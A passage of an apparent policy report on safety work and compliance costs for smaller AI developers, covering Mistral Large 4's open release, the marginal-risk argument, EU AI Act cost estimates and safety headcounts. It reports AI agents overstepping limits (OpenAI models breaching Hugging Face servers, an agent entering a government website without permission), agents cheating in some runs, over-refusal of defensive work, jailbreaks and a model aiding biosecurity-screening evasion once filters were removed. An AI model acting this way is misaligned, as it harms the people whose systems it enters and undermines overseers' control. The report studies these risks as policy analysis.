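A model can also fail by refusing too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the top score. Large 4's willingness to do defensive work counts in its favour on this measure.

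None of these cyber figures can substitute for a result in biology. In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI (2025) reported that two of Mistral's Pixtral models were 18 to 40 times as likely as leading models to give dangerous output on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Those models are old now and Enkrypt AI sells this kind of testing, so the figure is weak evidence about Large 4. But it is a reason to want separate results for biology and chemistry, where Mistral published no comparable headline figure. Separate results are also desirable for manipulation and loss of control, where Mistral published no such figure either.

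### Mistral's case for open release

Mistral argues that security teams need a model that no provider can restrict or switch off. Two events in the summer of 2026 support this. In June, a US export-control order left customers without Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for almost three weeks. In July, OpenAI's models breached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's team tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but switched to an open model from Z.ai after Anthropic's refused much of the work. Mistral adds that attackers increasingly jailbreak closed models, so defenders need equally capable tools.

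A developer can help defenders without publishing the weights. It can vet security teams and give them a less restricted version, as Mistral did for three weeks in October. It can also license the weights privately to banks or hospitals that worry about losing access. Private copies can leak, but that is a smaller risk than letting everyone download the model. Stock says "it's impossible to cut off access" to public weights, and that includes access by criminals.

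The Hugging Face case also shows that defenders already had a usable open model in July. Large 4 benefits organisations that won't run a Chinese one by giving them another option. Attackers gain nothing comparable, since they presumably don't care where a model comes from. But releasing Large 4 adds little risk only if it is no better at attacking than the Chinese models, which a developer has to test.

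In a CNBC interview on 29 September 2026, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the US debate about safety "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). Earlier that month, an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website without permission. Mensch argued that agents with many tools do unexpected things, so companies need systems to contain them. Mistral gives its business customers monitoring for their agents, but has no plans to slow the development of its own models.

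Mensch is right that these incidents were containment failures, which a debate about slowing down does not fix. But the day before the interview, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its safety standards. Abandoning a finished model is expensive, so it is hard to see the cancellation as mere cover. The monitoring Mistral supplies to its customers also does nothing about strangers who download the weights.

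Mensch also said that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation would close the gap "very significantly". If he is right, the next model will need something close to a frontier company's safety work, and Mistral should already be hiring for it.

### The marginal-risk argument

A follower's best argument for doing less is that its model adds little danger if equally capable ones are already public. The simplest version assumes that attackers use the best tool they can get. Let *b* be the capability of the best model already available in some field, and *c* that of the new one. The added harm is then

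harm(max(*b*, *c*)) − harm(*b*)

which is zero whenever *c* is no greater than *b*.

When this holds, it saves a lot of work. A developer whose model is clearly weaker at biology than one anybody can download has little reason to run months of laboratory trials with novices. It still has to do the screening that shows its model is weaker. It also still needs product safeguards, because a company whose chatbot encourages a user to self-harm can't defend itself by saying that other chatbots would have done the same.

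The argument is fairly strong for Large 4 on finding flaws in software, because DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's models score higher on the cyber index. Large 4 is also expensive for an attacker to use. Nolan reports that running a task on the preview cost over four times as much as on comparable open models, although the released version uses fewer tokens. The argument is unproven on attacking software, because the index leaves out exploits and the preview scored higher than any other model on the index's reproduce-and-patch test, which is probably the closest to an attacker's work. Mistral could settle the matter by giving Large 4 and DeepSeek's model the same exploit-writing tasks, with refusals removed from both, which would take much less work than a full evaluation.

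The argument fails if *b* is the wrong model. A developer that publishes weights cannot use GPT-6.2 Astra as *b*, because OpenAI keeps filters around that model and can withdraw it. *b* has to be a model that an attacker can get with as few restrictions as the published weights. The comparison also has to account for cost and size, because a model that runs on a laptop can add risk even if a much larger one with the same skills is already public.

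The formula also works badly for accidents, because it assumes an attacker who picks the most capable model. An accident, such as deleting a customer's files, comes from whichever agent the customer installed, so the relevant comparison is with the model the customer would otherwise have used. For example, a weak agent that cheats in 18% of runs adds harm if it replaces a stronger one that cheats in 1%.

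Developers should make this comparison shortly before release, when they know what is available. The DeepSeek version in Mistral's chart is labeled 1017, which presumably means 17 October, eleven days after the preview of Large 4. At the preview, Mistral would have had to compare against a different version.

The argument has a further problem when several followers use it at once. Two laboratories that plan to publish similar models in the same month can each say that the other's release makes its own harmless, though both models are better than anything available before. Small improvements also add up. On the cyber index, six of the open models in Mistral's chart scored 36, 41, 50, 51, 56 and 57. If they had come out in that order, no release after the first would have raised the best available score by more than nine points, but together the later five would have raised it by 21. Each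 developer could have called its own contribution small, and possibly none would have tested how dangerous the models had become.

One solution is to compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best thoroughly evaluated open model, and to run a full evaluation once the new model is more capable by a set amount. The developer whose model crosses that threshold runs the expensive evaluation and publishes the results, and developers of less capable models can rely on them. This is fair to small laboratories because the duty depends on the model's capability, not on who built it.

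Developers could also agree on a minimum standard that everyone meets. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model, and proposes a shared standard of defences that developers already use. Companies can adopt such a standard fairly easily for hosted models. It is less useful for open-weight models, because users can remove many of the defences.

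### Hosted models and published weights

The developer of a hosted model can keep improving its safeguards after launch, and needs staff to adjust them and to notice when an adjustment has made things worse. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, repeatedly runs a set of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless and borderline prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing almost all the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7 got worse at refusing hazardous prompts, and its score on them fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80%. Changes to the filters around the models caused both shifts.

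Publishing the weights moves most of this work to before the release. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the outer filters switched off, the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the hosted service would have refused ordinary users even if nobody had found the fault. If OpenAI had published the early version's weights, anyone could have run it without the outer filters, and OpenAI could not have recalled the copies.

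The check took less than three weeks, from first access on 26 October to the final report on 13 November. A developer planning an open release needs at least that long to check a single field, plus time for repairs and retesting.

The release method can greatly change how many people a developer needs, even when the total work is the same. Suppose a model needs 12 person-months of safeguards and testing, and the developer has two months between finishing the model and launching it. If it publishes the weights at launch, it has to finish all the work in those two months, which takes six people. If it hosts the model and opens it to a few customers first, it might have two people do four person-months of work before launch and one person do the other eight over the following eight months. The hosted developer needs two people at its peak instead of six, but it has to keep watching for abuse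 as long as the service runs.

A developer can also combine the two, as Mistral did, and use a hosted preview to find problems before it publishes the weights. This suits a small team because outside testers do some of the work and the developer can still withdraw the model. But Mistral limited its ability to act on bad results by announcing on 6 October, before the testers had finished, that it would publish the weights by the end of the month. It also kept training the model during those three weeks, and the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. Results from the preview may not hold for a model that improved this much. A developer using this plan should freeze the model before the last round of tests, or repeat the important tests on the final version, and should announce a release date only after seeing the results.

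After releasing a model's weights, the developer still has to investigate incidents, answer regulators and warn users about faults, though it can't make anyone install a corrected version. Mistral also offers Large 4 through its own service, so it needs people to monitor that service as well as a larger team before each release of weights.

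## What compliance costs in money and working time

Most published estimates of the AI Act's costs cover high-risk systems, such as hiring software, rather than general-purpose models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) does cover general-purpose models, and estimates that compliance costs 0.07% to 1.34% of a developer's total investment in a model, with the highest percentage for the smallest models analyzed. These percentages are early and rough, but the calculation behind them shows which compliance costs rise with model size and which do not.

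### The Future Society's estimate

The Future Society, a policy organisation that favoured stricter rules, published its estimate in December 2023, when the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act and the Code of Practice did not exist. It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version under discussion. Article 28b would have covered every foundation model, including open-source ones, and required providers to test their models throughout development, involve independent experts, write extensive documentation and set up a quality management system (written procedures, with records showing that staff follow them).

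For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, The Future Society assumed that internal evaluation would take five extra people three months. At San Francisco wages, the three operations and legal staff would each earn €200,000 a year, and the two red-teamers or research scientists would each earn €424,906, the highest salary The Future Society found in a job advertisement.

(3 × 200,000 + 2 × 424,906) × 3/12 ≈ €362,500

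It assumed that this work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute.

An outside evaluation came to about €92,000, which covers ten days of an expert's time at $3,000 a day, €30,000 in flat fees, and the equivalent of one and a half employees helping the evaluators for a month. One model in ten would fail and need a second evaluation, which raises the average to €101,162. At 10^26 FLOP, an evaluation lasts three months and nine models in ten fail the first time.

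Documentation and the quality system cost €360,000 regardless of the model's size. The Future Society took this figure from the Commission's earlier work on high-risk systems.

| Training compute | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality system | Total | Investment in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | €61 million | 1.34% |
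| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

Between the top and bottom rows the cost of compliance rises 1.7-fold while the investment rises 33-fold, so the percentage falls.

The investment figures are much too high for a small developer. For every size of model, The Future Society included €41.4 million for a year of labour, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. At 10^24 FLOP, labour makes up two-thirds of the total. A laboratory that spent €5 million on staff and the same amount on hardware as in that estimate would have invested about €24 million, and a compliance cost of €824,000 would be 3.4% of that.

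Wages have the opposite effect, since San Francisco salaries are usually two to three times those in the EU, according to The Future Society. But it also assumed that the five evaluators would join an existing red team, so a developer without one would have to pay for that too.

The final Act changed what a developer has to pay for. Below 10^25 FLOP, a provider normally has to provide only documentation and a copyright policy, so the €824,000 estimate is far too high for a project like Apertus. Above the threshold, the estimate may be too low, because it includes nothing for securing the model's parameters or for having someone available to report an incident within two days.

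### Official and industry figures for high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), published with its first proposal, put the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with verification adding another 2–5%. Businesses and public authorities that develop or use high-risk systems would pay these costs, while a company that only trains general-purpose models would pay none of them.

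The official cost figures for a single application are small. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, which was negative about the draft assessment, lists two direct compliance costs of no more than €8,000 each per application, and verification costs of €3,000 to €7,500.

These amounts exclude the cost of a quality management system. Commission staff explained in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that most companies making AI systems already had one, so including it would be misleading. A new AI company is less likely to have one than a medical device manufacturer. CEPS, the think tank that led the study behind the assessment, estimates in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that setting up a system from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it.

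The best-known industry estimate is much larger, at €31 billion over five years. The Center for Data Innovation made the estimate in 2021, and Mueller presented it in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The Center also said that a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. CEPS objected that the €31 billion estimate applied its own 17% figure to all spending on AI. That figure was meant only for high-risk systems, about a tenth of the total, and only for companies that didn't already meet any of the requirements.

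CEPS is right about the €31 billion figure. The €400,000 figure is easier to defend because it is roughly the top of CEPS's own range plus a year's maintenance. It seems reasonable as a first-year maximum for a small firm with no quality system.

*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece against the Act in The Parliament Magazine, gives a more recent industry figure of €300,000 a year, which it attributes to a 2025 study by the German AI Association. More than €200,000 of this is for certification and €100,000 is for personnel. The Act does not require providers to have general-purpose models certified, so only the personnel part is comparable for a model developer.

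### What the Digital Omnibus was expected to save

Savings estimates give an indirect view of costs. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the 2026 amendment, projected savings of €297 million to €433 million, and the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) itemises them per year:

- €222.75 million from dropping companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI
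- €68 million to €204 million from delaying the high-risk rules until technical standards were ready
- €2.5 million from simpler paperwork for small mid-caps
- about €150,000 from fewer registrations of systems exempt from the high-risk rules
- €3.7 million for public authorities

No item on the list comes from the duties of general-purpose model providers. The staff document says there was no reliable evidence for estimating the cost of the remaining measures.

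The largest item, staff training, is also weakly supported. In a survey of companies in the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme, 36% put their extra annual compliance cost at €10,000 or less and 8% put it above €100,000. Because large companies were overrepresented and many firms would train their staff anyway, the Commission assumed an average of €1,000 and multiplied it by 222,750 companies that use AI. Eunews (2025) attributed savings of at least €225 million a year to simplifications for smaller firms, including lighter technical documentation, but nearly all of that sum comes from the staff-training item, which covers all companies with more than ten employees that use AI.

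The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a still larger figure, savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but for the whole digital package, which also changes the rules on data and cookies. The German AI Association (2026) cited this figure as reflecting "the genuine scale of the problem" for start-ups and smaller companies under the AI rules. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the estimates simplistic and one-sided, and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings.

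No similar public cost estimate seems to exist for the final Code of Practice, so a developer above the threshold has to estimate the cost itself, task by task.

### An estimate in hours from New York

New York's RAISE Act is one of the few AI laws with an estimate of the working time needed to comply. Rinehart (2025) opposed the bill in the op-ed *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* and used several leading language models to estimate, from the bill's text, how many hours a frontier company would need. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At 1,700 hours a year per full-time employee, that is 0.6 to 1.7 FTE in the first year and 0.2 to 0.9 FTE afterwards.

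This is weak evidence, since nobody measured the work and the legislature later amended the bill. At the time of the estimates, the bill also required a yearly independent audit, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). Still, an opponent of the law had little reason to choose a method that made compliance look cheap, and even the highest estimate is under two people.

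The hours also exclude the fees that developers pay to fund the state office enforcing the final law, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Most non-frontier developers are below the law's thresholds and would pay neither the fees nor the wages for those hours.

### Prices for the technical work

To compare these sums with the cost of a team, we assume that one FTE costs the employer €120,000 a year, or €10,000 per person-month. The average salary in The Future Society's evaluation team is about €290,000, or €97,000 to €145,000 when divided by two or three to reflect lower European pay. The Commission's staff document uses €40 an hour for information services, or €68,000 a year, but that is an average for ordinary office work and is too low to hire a specialist in model evaluation.

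| Item | Price | Equivalent in staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation, model of 10^24 FLOP | €150,000 at the assumed salary | 15 person-months |
| One outside evaluation, standard | about €58,000 in fees | 6 person-months, plus 1.5 of the developer's own |
| One outside evaluation, stringent | about €113,000 in fees | 11 person-months, plus 4.5 of the developer's own |
| Setting up a quality system | €193,000 to €330,000 | 19 to 33 person-months |
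| Maintaining it for a year | €71,400 | 7 person-months |

The working time and fees in the first three rows come from The Future Society, and the prices in the last two come from CEPS. A developer that released one 10^24 FLOP model a year, with internal evaluation and one standard outside evaluation, would need 16.5 person-months of its own staff time, or about 1.4 FTE, and €58,000 for the evaluators.

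The outside fees are uncertain because, when The Future Society wrote, universities and non-profits such as METR did most outside evaluations, so there was no real market price. It based its €30,000 flat fee on other industries, where assessing a product cost from €4,500 for low-voltage equipment to €55,000 for construction products. Checking paperwork is cheaper than testing a model. The Scrutiny Board's document gives €1,000 to €2,000 a day for auditing a quality system, compared with The Future Society's $3,000 for an expert evaluator.

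Computing time is a smaller item for a mid-sized model. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, priced a different duty, under which frontier companies would publish a small copy of each large model. They put the cost at $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier training budget. Their figures count computing and hosting but no wages, and imply a price of $12.29 per GPU-hour on Amazon's cloud. At that price, running a model on eight GPUs day and night for two weeks of tests costs

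8 × 24 × 14 × $12.29 ≈ $33,000

The people who build the tests and check the results will usually cost more than the computers, even when a trillion-parameter model needs more hardware or agents working on long tasks need more hours.

Wages make up most of the cost of expert red-teaming. The two specialists on The Future Society's team cost €212,000 for three months in San Francisco, more than the three legal and operations staff together. A small developer that needs a biologist or an exploit writer for only a few weeks would do better to pay a daily rate, which at $3,000 comes to $45,000 for fifteen days.

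Trials with novices also need participants, supervision and sometimes laboratory space. Suppose 40 people each spend five days on a trial at €200 a day, and two experts each spend 20 days designing, supervising and marking it at $3,000 a day. That comes to €40,000 for the participants plus $120,000 for the experts, before any laboratory costs. It makes sense for a small developer to run such a trial only when cheaper tests leave real doubt.

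### Why fixed costs weigh more on small developers

Many of these costs hardly depend on the size of the developer. Someone has to read the same rules and write the same kinds of documents, and a test for cyberattack skills takes as long to build for a small company as for a large one. If cost is a fixed sum *F* plus a share *s* of the investment *I*, then as a proportion of investment it is

*F*/*I* + *s*

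The first term shrinks as the project grows. The following figures are illustrative, with *F* at €300,000 and *s* at 0.1%:

| Investment in the project | Compliance cost | Share of investment | FTE at €120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 million | €305,000 | 6.1% | 2.5 |
| €20 million | €320,000 | 1.6% | 2.7 |
| €100 million | €400,000 | 0.4% | 3.3 |

The Future Society's own totals fit a steeper version of this pattern. A line through its smallest and largest models gives a fixed cost of about €805,000 plus 0.03% of investment. Extending that line to a €5 million project gives a compliance cost of 16% of investment. The final Act doesn't impose those duties on a project that small, but the result shows that the headline range of 0.07% to 1.34% is a poor guide to small developers' costs.

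Fixed compliance costs are highest, relative to the cost of the project, for companies that modify existing models. Research cited by Williams and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model typically costs less than 1% of what it cost to train originally. If the original training cost €5 million, fine-tuning would cost under €50,000, and a fixed compliance cost of €300,000 would be more than six times that.

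Official documents agree that compliance weighs more heavily on smaller firms, but they don't measure by how much. The Commission's 2021 summary accepts that small firms with high-risk systems would bear similar costs to large ones. Its Omnibus proposal says that compliance affects small and mid-sized companies disproportionately, but gives no figure. Assessment prices from other industries are consistent with this because they are set per product, but they don't measure what small and large firms actually paid.

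Some costs grow with the number of staff to train or users to monitor. Others are fixed, so a developer that releases more models pays less per model. At the top of CEPS's range, a quality system costs €615,600 over four years, including annual maintenance. A developer that released eight models in that time would pay about €77,000 for each.

### Do compliance costs entrench large firms?

If compliance takes 6% of a small competitor's budget and 0.4% of a large one's, it gives the large company an advantage unrelated to the quality of its models. Some small companies may give up or never start. Morgan Lewis similarly warned that the overhead of keeping records under New York's bill could push some organisations out of the market.

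A theoretical model supports the concern for companies that adapt other developers' models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game between a general-purpose developer and a specialist. The developer invests in safety first, and the specialist then adds to it. They share revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Without regulation, the developer gains from making its model safer because that makes the product safer too.

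If the law sets a minimum level of safety for the specialist alone, the developer can cut its own safety spending, because the specialist has to make up the difference. If the minimum is low, the product can end up less safe than with no rule, and the developer often gains at the specialist's expense. Appropriate minimums for both companies can leave both better off. This result depends on assumed cost and revenue functions, so it can't show how large the effect would be in practice, but it is a reason not to place all the duties on whoever modifies a model last.

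The usual reply to the entrenchment argument is that the duties rise with compute. The Code's safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). New York's bill originally covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, and it exempted universities doing academic research (DLA Piper, 2025). Under rules like these, a €5 million project does not face the large fixed costs.

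The New York bill's sponsors also argued that companies had shown such duties to be feasible. Gounardes (2025), in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, pointed to Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others that had voluntarily signed the EU's Code. This is good evidence that the duties are feasible for Microsoft, but weaker evidence for small companies, since one without a systemic-risk model could sign without taking on the Code's expensive duties.

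The reply about compute is convincing for the smallest developers but less so for those near the threshold, where compliance grows from perhaps a few person-months of paperwork to the full set of safety duties. The threshold is also getting cheaper to reach. The Future Society assumed €192 million of hardware for a model at the threshold. At the speed assumed above for Mistral's chips, 10^25 FLOP takes 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $34 million at the same $12.29 an hour. Long-term contracts are usually cheaper.

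Compliance is a heavier financial burden for small companies. The Future Society's figure of €981,000 for a model at the threshold is less than 0.3% of the $400 million revenue run rate that Mistral passed in 2025. It is about a fifth of the payroll of a forty-person start-up, which is €4.8 million at the salary assumed here. The Code's simplified governance for smaller firms removes little of the evaluation work. However, few companies that small train models above 10^25 FLOP today.

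## What public headcount figures show

Public figures on safety staff are too limited for a developer to hire in proportion to other companies, though that would be faster than estimating the staff needed for each task. Few companies publish a number, and outsiders who count safety staff rarely define a safety role. Two counts of OpenAI's safety staff, made less than a year apart, differ by a factor of eight.

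### Four frontier companies

The best-known figure comes from a Bloomberg columnist, Parmy Olson. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote in March that the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI:

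373 ÷ 11,000 ≈ 3.4%

Olson called the count "a rough estimate". Mentat adds that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" could mean alignment research, red-teaming, policy or moderation. The column is paywalled and Mentat is a second-hand source, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

OpenAI's share of the total is better documented. Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Elon Musk and Sam Altman court case that about 200 people work on safety there (The Verge Today, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). He described teams for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness for severe risks, alignment, the written rules for model behaviour, and investigations. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by Evans (2026), so its safety staff were roughly 4.4% of the workforce.

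If Olson's total includes about 200 people at OpenAI, the other three companies have about 170 between them. Nearly all of those 170 must work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because Mentat puts xAI's team at two or three. The 3.4% is therefore an average across very different companies, and possibly none of them is close to it.

Narrower definitions of safety staff give much smaller numbers. Fortune (2024) reported that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 OpenAI employees who had worked on the safety of AGI (a hypothetical AI as capable as people across most tasks). That number can't be compared with Kolter's figure of 200 for 2026 to measure growth, because Kolter's figure includes people who build guardrails for current products.

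Differences in total headcount also make safety staffing percentages hard to compare. OpenAI planned to grow to 8,000 people by the end of 2026. If its safety staff stayed at 200, their share would fall to 2.5%. Much of the growth at these companies is in sales. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's open positions in March and 28% of OpenAI's, the largest category at both. Google DeepMind needs few salespeople because Google's existing sales organisation handles its Gemini models. A safety team of the same size would therefore make up a larger share of the workforce at Google DeepMind than at a similar company with its own sales department.

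### A survey of the whole field

A broader survey from September 2025 estimated that about 1,100 FTE worked on AI safety, with 620 in technical work at 68 active organisations and 489 in policy, governance and advocacy at another 45. The researcher used an AI tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. For large companies, the estimates relied partly on published research. They were 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus 10 governance staff each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The total of 25 for OpenAI is an eighth of Kolter's figure.

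Several readers of the survey thought its count was too low because it covered people at organisations known for AI safety and missed those doing similar work at universities, Chinese institutes and other companies. Another reader was surprised by how few people it listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But an employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought the centre's figure of 25 FTE was too high, because perhaps only a quarter of its work was relevant to governing very advanced AI. The survey's technical list also includes one organisation twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

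The researcher acknowledged that the survey left out people who split their time between safety and ordinary model development. This matters a great deal for small developers, where splitting time is normal. The survey also omits Mistral, Cohere, Naver, G42, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It is more useful as a rough guide to the labour market. If only several hundred people do technical safety work full-time, and many of them specialise in subjects such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), a start-up that needs an experienced evaluator has few candidates.

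### Figures for non-frontier developers

The best figure for a developer outside the leading group comes from Z.ai, which is on the border of the frontier. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time equivalent (FTE) researchers and engineers work in teams focused mainly on technical safety research. Z.ai reported "10+" technical FTE in its Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention and classifiers that detect harmful requests or answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered with the names of their teams but gave no numbers.

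In July 2025, Z.ai declined to answer this question for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), citing confidentiality. In December, it told the institute that it had "20~30" people, counting its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Post-training turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and much of it has nothing to do with safety. The later drop to 10+ could therefore reflect a narrower definition, even if nobody left.

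Z.ai has 981 employees, so the 2026 figure is about 1% of its workforce and the December figure is 2% to 3.1%. Both leave out lawyers, policy staff and anyone else without a technical job. The company reported both figures itself, and two of its other answers are hard to reconcile. In July 2025 it said it had published a safety framework and was putting it into practice, but a year later it said it had not yet published one.

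xAI gave the July 2025 survey a more precise answer, with three safety engineers and one person in product safety. That is a low figure for a company competing at the frontier, and xAI did not respond in 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond either, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The survey covered nine companies, and Cohere, Naver and G42 were not among them.

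Public projects such as Apertus are hard to compare with companies. Apertus has no safety group, so counting safety staff by team gives zero, even though its contributors did safety work. Z.ai has about ten safety staff, but one example is not enough to establish a norm for companies with about a thousand employees.

### Estimating one developer's staff

An outsider can usually estimate a range for the size of a single developer's safety staff. The low figure includes only people whose main job is clearly safety, and the high figure adds everyone who might reasonably count and treats them all as full-time. Team pages and staff profiles are the best source for the low figure, while the contributor lists of technical reports help with the high one. Company filings give the total number of employees and sometimes break it down by function, but the number in a category such as "research and development"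 is only an upper limit on the technical safety staff within it.

Suppose a developer has 300 employees. Its technical report credits eight people with safety training or testing. The team page already lists two of them as safety staff, and another has left the company, so the report adds five people to the safety headcount.

| Source | What it shows | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team page | 3 people with safety titles | 3 | 3 |
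| Technical report | 5 more current employees credited with safety work | 0 | 5 |
| Staff profiles | 4 security engineers and 1 lawyer working on AI rules | 0 | 5 |
| Job advertisements | 2 vacancies for safety engineers | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 13 |

Safety staff make up somewhere between 1% and 4.3% of the workforce, so an outsider couldn't tell whether this company is above or below Olson's average. Asking the developer how the five people from the report divide their time would be the quickest way to narrow that range. If each spends a quarter of the year on safety, they add 1.25 FTE to the total.

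Vacancies don't add to a company's headcount because the company hasn't filled them. Denain and Hutcheson, who analysed job postings at frontier companies for the research group Epoch AI, warn that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or to none. The content of job advertisements is more useful than their number. An advertisement for a company's first head of safety, for example, is good evidence that nobody has held that job before.

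Because some people work on safety only part-time, an estimate can be too high if it counts every contributor to a safety chapter as a full-time employee, or too low if it counts only people with safety titles. Author lists can also include interns and university partners who were never on the payroll. Reports rarely show how long each person worked on a project, so someone who ran one benchmark for a week looks the same as someone who worked on safeguards all year.

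If a developer hires 50 content moderators through an agency, they don't appear in its headcount, but if it employs them directly and calls them safety staff, it appears to have a large safety team, even if none of them could test a model for dangerous capabilities. Companies also staff data labelling differently. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings for this work at xAI, which seems to prefer doing it in-house, while other companies tend to outsource it or make the hiring less visible. Moderators and labellers should be counted separately from other safety staff.

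Staff shared with product or research teams are the largest problem at small companies, and reorganisations at OpenAI show that big companies have it too. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI was combining safety and research under a new vice president and that Johannes Heidecke was leaving. The Future of Life Institute's index that month still listed him as leading Safety Systems.

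OpenAI later moved its work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. A count by team name would show a loss of safety staff even if everyone kept doing the same work. The Next Web points out that the move puts the analysis close to the engineering, and that a central team's warnings can be filed and ignored. But staff whose manager also has a launch date to meet may have only leftover time for safety. A headcount can't distinguish between these outcomes, so it also helps to know who decides how shared staff spend their time.

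Job titles are also unreliable. Of the groups Kolter described at OpenAI, only the safety systems team has "safety" in its name. Someone searching staff profiles for that word would miss people working on preparedness, alignment and model policy. At another company, the same search might include employees who handle workplace safety rather than AI safety.

### Publication share as a substitute

Because headcounts are so uncertain, another possible measure is the share of a company's publications that concern safety. One analyst tried this for three frontier companies, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A Gemini model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, and the analyst then fitted a trend for each company. Anthropic's safety share had fallen clearly over time,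 while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's had risen slightly. The companies' statistical ranges overlapped or nearly did, so the data don't support a firm ranking.

Critics soon found that the analysis missed much of Anthropic's safety work because it used the company's main research page and not its separate alignment blog. One reader listed more than a dozen missing items. The decline at Anthropic might partly reflect where its researchers post. Another reader noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers safety's share of its publications. All three companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models, but have less reason to hide safety research, so their publications probably overstate the share of effort that goes into safety.

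The analyst accepted several of these points and had already called the link between publications and actual effort doubtful. Another problem is that a blog post and a year-long study each count as one item.

Publication share is an even worse measure for non-frontier developers. Many publish one technical report per model, which is too few for a meaningful percentage. Fully open projects like Apertus also publish their capability work, which largely removes the bias towards safety and makes comparison with a secretive company unfair. Most of what a small safety team does, such as adjusting filters, answering regulators and controlling access to model weights, never becomes a paper. Readers can learn more from the tests described in the safety chapter of a developer's latest report than from the share.

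### Why 3.4% is a poor staffing rule

Olson's ratio gives about 2, 10 and 34 safety staff for companies of 60, 300 and 1,000 employees. Relying on these plausible-looking numbers is risky because much safety work depends on the model, the number of releases and the hours during which something can go wrong, rather than growing in proportion to the workforce.

Consider incident response. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had a documented emergency plan with a named incident commander and a duty roster covering all 24 hours. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes

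24 × 365 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 5.2 FTE

if each employee works 1,700 hours a year. A company can manage with fewer by letting people stay at home on call, and engineers from other teams can take turns. But the two safety staff at a company of 60 couldn't share the roster between them for long, and an incident there is no more likely to happen during office hours than one at Google.

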